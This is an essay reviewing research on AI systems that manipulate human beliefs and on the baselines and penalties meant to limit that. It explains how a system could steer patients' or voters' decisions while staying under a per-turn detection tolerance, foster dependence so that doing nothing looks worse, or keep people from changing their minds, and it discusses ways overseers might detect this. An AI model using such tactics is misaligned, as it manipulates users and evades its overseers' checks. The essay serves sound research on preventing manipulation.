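Current models don't seem to persuade people in small, even steps. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked for their belief after every message. Of the 84 people whose answers they sorted into groups, 44 ended up an average of about 0.04 closer to the model's side. The other 40 ended up an average of about 0.44 closer, after moving a long way early and then drifting partly back. Checking each turn against a tolerance of 0.05 would have caught the large early moves. A test that measured belief only at the end would have missed the peak, when someone might well have acted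 on the belief, for example by signing something.

But nobody had trained GPT-5 to stay under a limit. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes earlier research in which the effects of emotional appeals and changes of tone built up over many turns, even against entrenched opinions. A slower approach might therefore work as well.

### Steering within the tolerance

Suppose a patient's baseline confidence in an operation is 0.70, the tolerance is 0.10, and she will agree to the operation if her confidence reaches 0.75. Any message that leaves her confidence between 0.60 and 0.80 passes. The system can truthfully tell her about the surgeon's record, which would leave her at 0.78, or about the long recovery, which would leave her at 0.68. Both messages pass, so the system can determine whether she has the operation by choosing which one to send.

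Shifts too small to be flagged can still change many decisions across a large population. Suppose everyone's baseline is 0.70 and the confidence they need before agreeing is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 70% would agree. A system that knows how much confidence each person needs can raise that to 80% or lower it to 60% without being flagged. Cutting the tolerance to 0.02 would reduce the range to between 68% and 72%, but people's answers often vary by more than 0.02 for no reason, so the test would flag many harmless messages.

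A better remedy is to measure choices as well as beliefs. The system can raise agreement from 70% to 80% by influencing only the one person in ten whose requirement lies just above the baseline, so average belief rises by at most one point. If overseers randomly give 400 people the system's messages and another 400 the baseline, a ten-point difference in agreement is about 3.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If individual beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, a one-point difference in average belief is only 0.7 standard errors and would probably go unnoticed. Comparing choices exposes steering across a population, but it can't identify which patients the system steered.

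Better prediction also makes the tolerance harder to set. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that predicts consequences in great detail will count almost any action as a departure from the baseline. A strong penalty would then stop it from acting, while a weak one would let harmful effects through. They want a distance measure that separates the changes people care about from the rest, rather than an agent that predicts less well, because the agent needs to foresee its side effects to avoid them.

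*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. If no influence is allowed, doing nothing is the only acceptable policy in most of the paper's examples.

The penalty's weight could instead depend on experience. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) starts from an earlier side-effects penalty. It raises the weight after a bad outcome and lowers it after a harmless one, until bad outcomes occur no more often than a chosen rate. This worked in coding tasks where the overseers were weaker than the agent they restrained. To apply it to manipulation, though, someone would first have to recognise the bad outcomes, which already requires a baseline.

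### Making silence worse

A system can also change what would happen without its messages. Suppose a woman who used to check her medicines with a pharmacist now asks a chatbot instead. A year later, after a careless answer from the chatbot, she gives the correct dose a probability of 0.55. She would have given it 0.40 if the chatbot hadn't answered, and 0.80 if she had never used a chatbot. The answer brought her 0.15 closer to the truth than silence would have, but she is 0.25 further from it than if she had never used the chatbot.

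Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar flaw in the stepwise baseline. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would crash it. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effects researchers use the baseline as a reference, not a standard. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that the default may be neither safe nor good, but that comparing with it excludes bad outcomes the agent didn't cause. This reasoning is sound when the agent had no part in creating the default, but it fails for the woman because the chatbot is one of the reasons silence would now leave her so badly informed.

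*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows why a system might benefit from creating such dependence. In its simplest model, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without an adviser, she always chooses the hard task. An adviser that benefits from her approval can invest in making her more reliant on it. Its influence over her, ε, runs from 0 to 1.

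The adviser benefits from its influence in later rounds, so how much influence it builds depends on how much it values those rounds. If the next round matters 0.6 times as much to the adviser as the current one, its influence levels off at 1/3. With a weight of 0.9, it levels off at 8/9, and with a weight of 0.99, at about 0.99.

Suppose the adviser then always recommends what the listener would have chosen anyway. She still gets 1 in every round, so the adviser passes a test that compares her results with what she would have achieved alone. But the value she is guaranteed, whatever the adviser recommends, has fallen from 1 to 1 − ε, which is only 1/9 when ε is 8/9.

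Measuring this guaranteed value would reveal the dependence before anyone exploited it. An overseer could approximate it by withholding the system from randomly chosen users for a day and testing how well they manage. If scores fell month after month, users would be losing the ability to manage without the system. For urgent medical questions, the overseer would have to use practice cases instead.

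Another remedy is to keep the older baseline, which is what the woman would believe if she had never used the chatbot. That restores the comparison with 0.80, but it brings back the incentive to offset, and her belief without the chatbot gets harder to forecast every year.

A developer could also reduce the reward for long-term plans. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action will help later. The agent then gains nothing from the early steps of a plan unless the overseer can see their value. This should discourage a hidden plan to make people dependent, although the overseer could easily mistake growing dependence for good service.

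Carroll and colleagues warn that a short horizon has its own risks. Clickbait gets a click immediately, but users later stop trusting the recommendations. A system that optimizes only one step ahead has an incentive to use clickbait, while one that optimizes further ahead may not. MONA's overseer could include the later loss of trust in the estimate, if the overseer foresees it.

### Holding people still

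Suppose the voter at 0.30 would have moved to 0.60 over a year by following the news. If the penalty is the distance from her starting belief, the system receives a penalty of 0.30 for leaving her alone and none for persuading her to ignore the news. This gives the system an incentive to prevent a change she would have made herself. A superhuman predictor could do this especially well, because it could identify the article that would change her mind and keep her from seeing it.

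Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, a conspiracy theorist who wants an AI system to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he stops believing in them. A system that maximises value according to Bob's initial preferences will keep showing them. If he loses interest by chance, it will show him more until he is a conspiracy theorist again. Asking him again every few months what he wants may not help, because he will give the same answer as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

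*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds the same assumption in two common practices. Developers may choose a fixed set of values as the target, or an assistant may infer a user's current preferences and aim at those. Neither method accounts for changes in the user or in society.

With the inaction baseline, the voter's move to 0.60 carries no penalty, and persuading her to stay at 0.30 carries a penalty of 0.30. Carroll and colleagues object that using such a baseline means giving up on helping people develop better than they would have alone. Kanwal and Tran add that some people are already on a harmful course, such as addiction, and may need an intervention.

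### Removing the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive to influence people instead of penalising the influence. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be one example.

A *path-specific objective* gives the system credit for the effects of its actions, except for those that work by changing the delicate part. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

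E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

where U is the total reward, ā is some default action, and Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed after the default.

In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 because the ice cream will have melted. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

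This is an improvement on penalising change, because the agent gains nothing by moving the person or by keeping the person in place. To use the objective, though, designers need an estimate of Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one:

- **Policy baseline.** Simulate how the person would develop under a trustworthy default policy. In their recommender experiment, the default chose topics at random.
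- **State baseline.** Use a rule for how people tend to change. In the experiment, the rule made each user's favourite topic slightly more preferred at every step.
- **Fixed state.** Use the person's current state, which is reasonable if it is unlikely to change much.

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the person. In the experiment, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts with little loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better. The results might differ more with real people followed for a year. Randomised trials couldn't fully settle which baseline worked best, because experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions.

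Using a fixed state can also bring back the problem of keeping people from changing. A recommender that scores its choices by Bob's current tastes has no incentive to preserve those tastes, but it will still show him conspiracy theories because he currently likes them. As a side effect, he may remain a conspiracy theorist.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected more generally that removing the incentive to influence people doesn't remove the influence. They imagined a game that chooses each new player's opponent and earns money when players buy weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate maces, but also learns how to use one. To prevent manipulation, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of maces hadn't changed.

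In the system's data, however, the change of opinion and the new skill always occur together. The designers removed the opinion from the calculation but left the skill in, so the system can attribute all the extra sales to the skill and will keep choosing opponents with maces, as it did before.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalising, so a recommender would show it even with no incentive to radicalise the user. One example is enough to disprove stability, but proving it is much harder.

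A path-specific objective can also remove incentives that designers want to keep. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an AI agent whose actions a person can veto. Honest information and manipulation both affect the outcome through what the person observes and then decides, so both cases meet the standard criterion for an incentive to control those observations. If designers remove every such path, the agent also loses its incentive to keep the person informed.

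*The Veto Variable* argues that a goal of promoting welfare generally leaves this incentive in place unless the goal values accurate observation and informed decisions for their own sake. A developer who wants a system to inform people without steering them therefore has to specify what an accurate belief would be. For political beliefs, that is the kind of judgment Farquhar and colleagues were trying to avoid.
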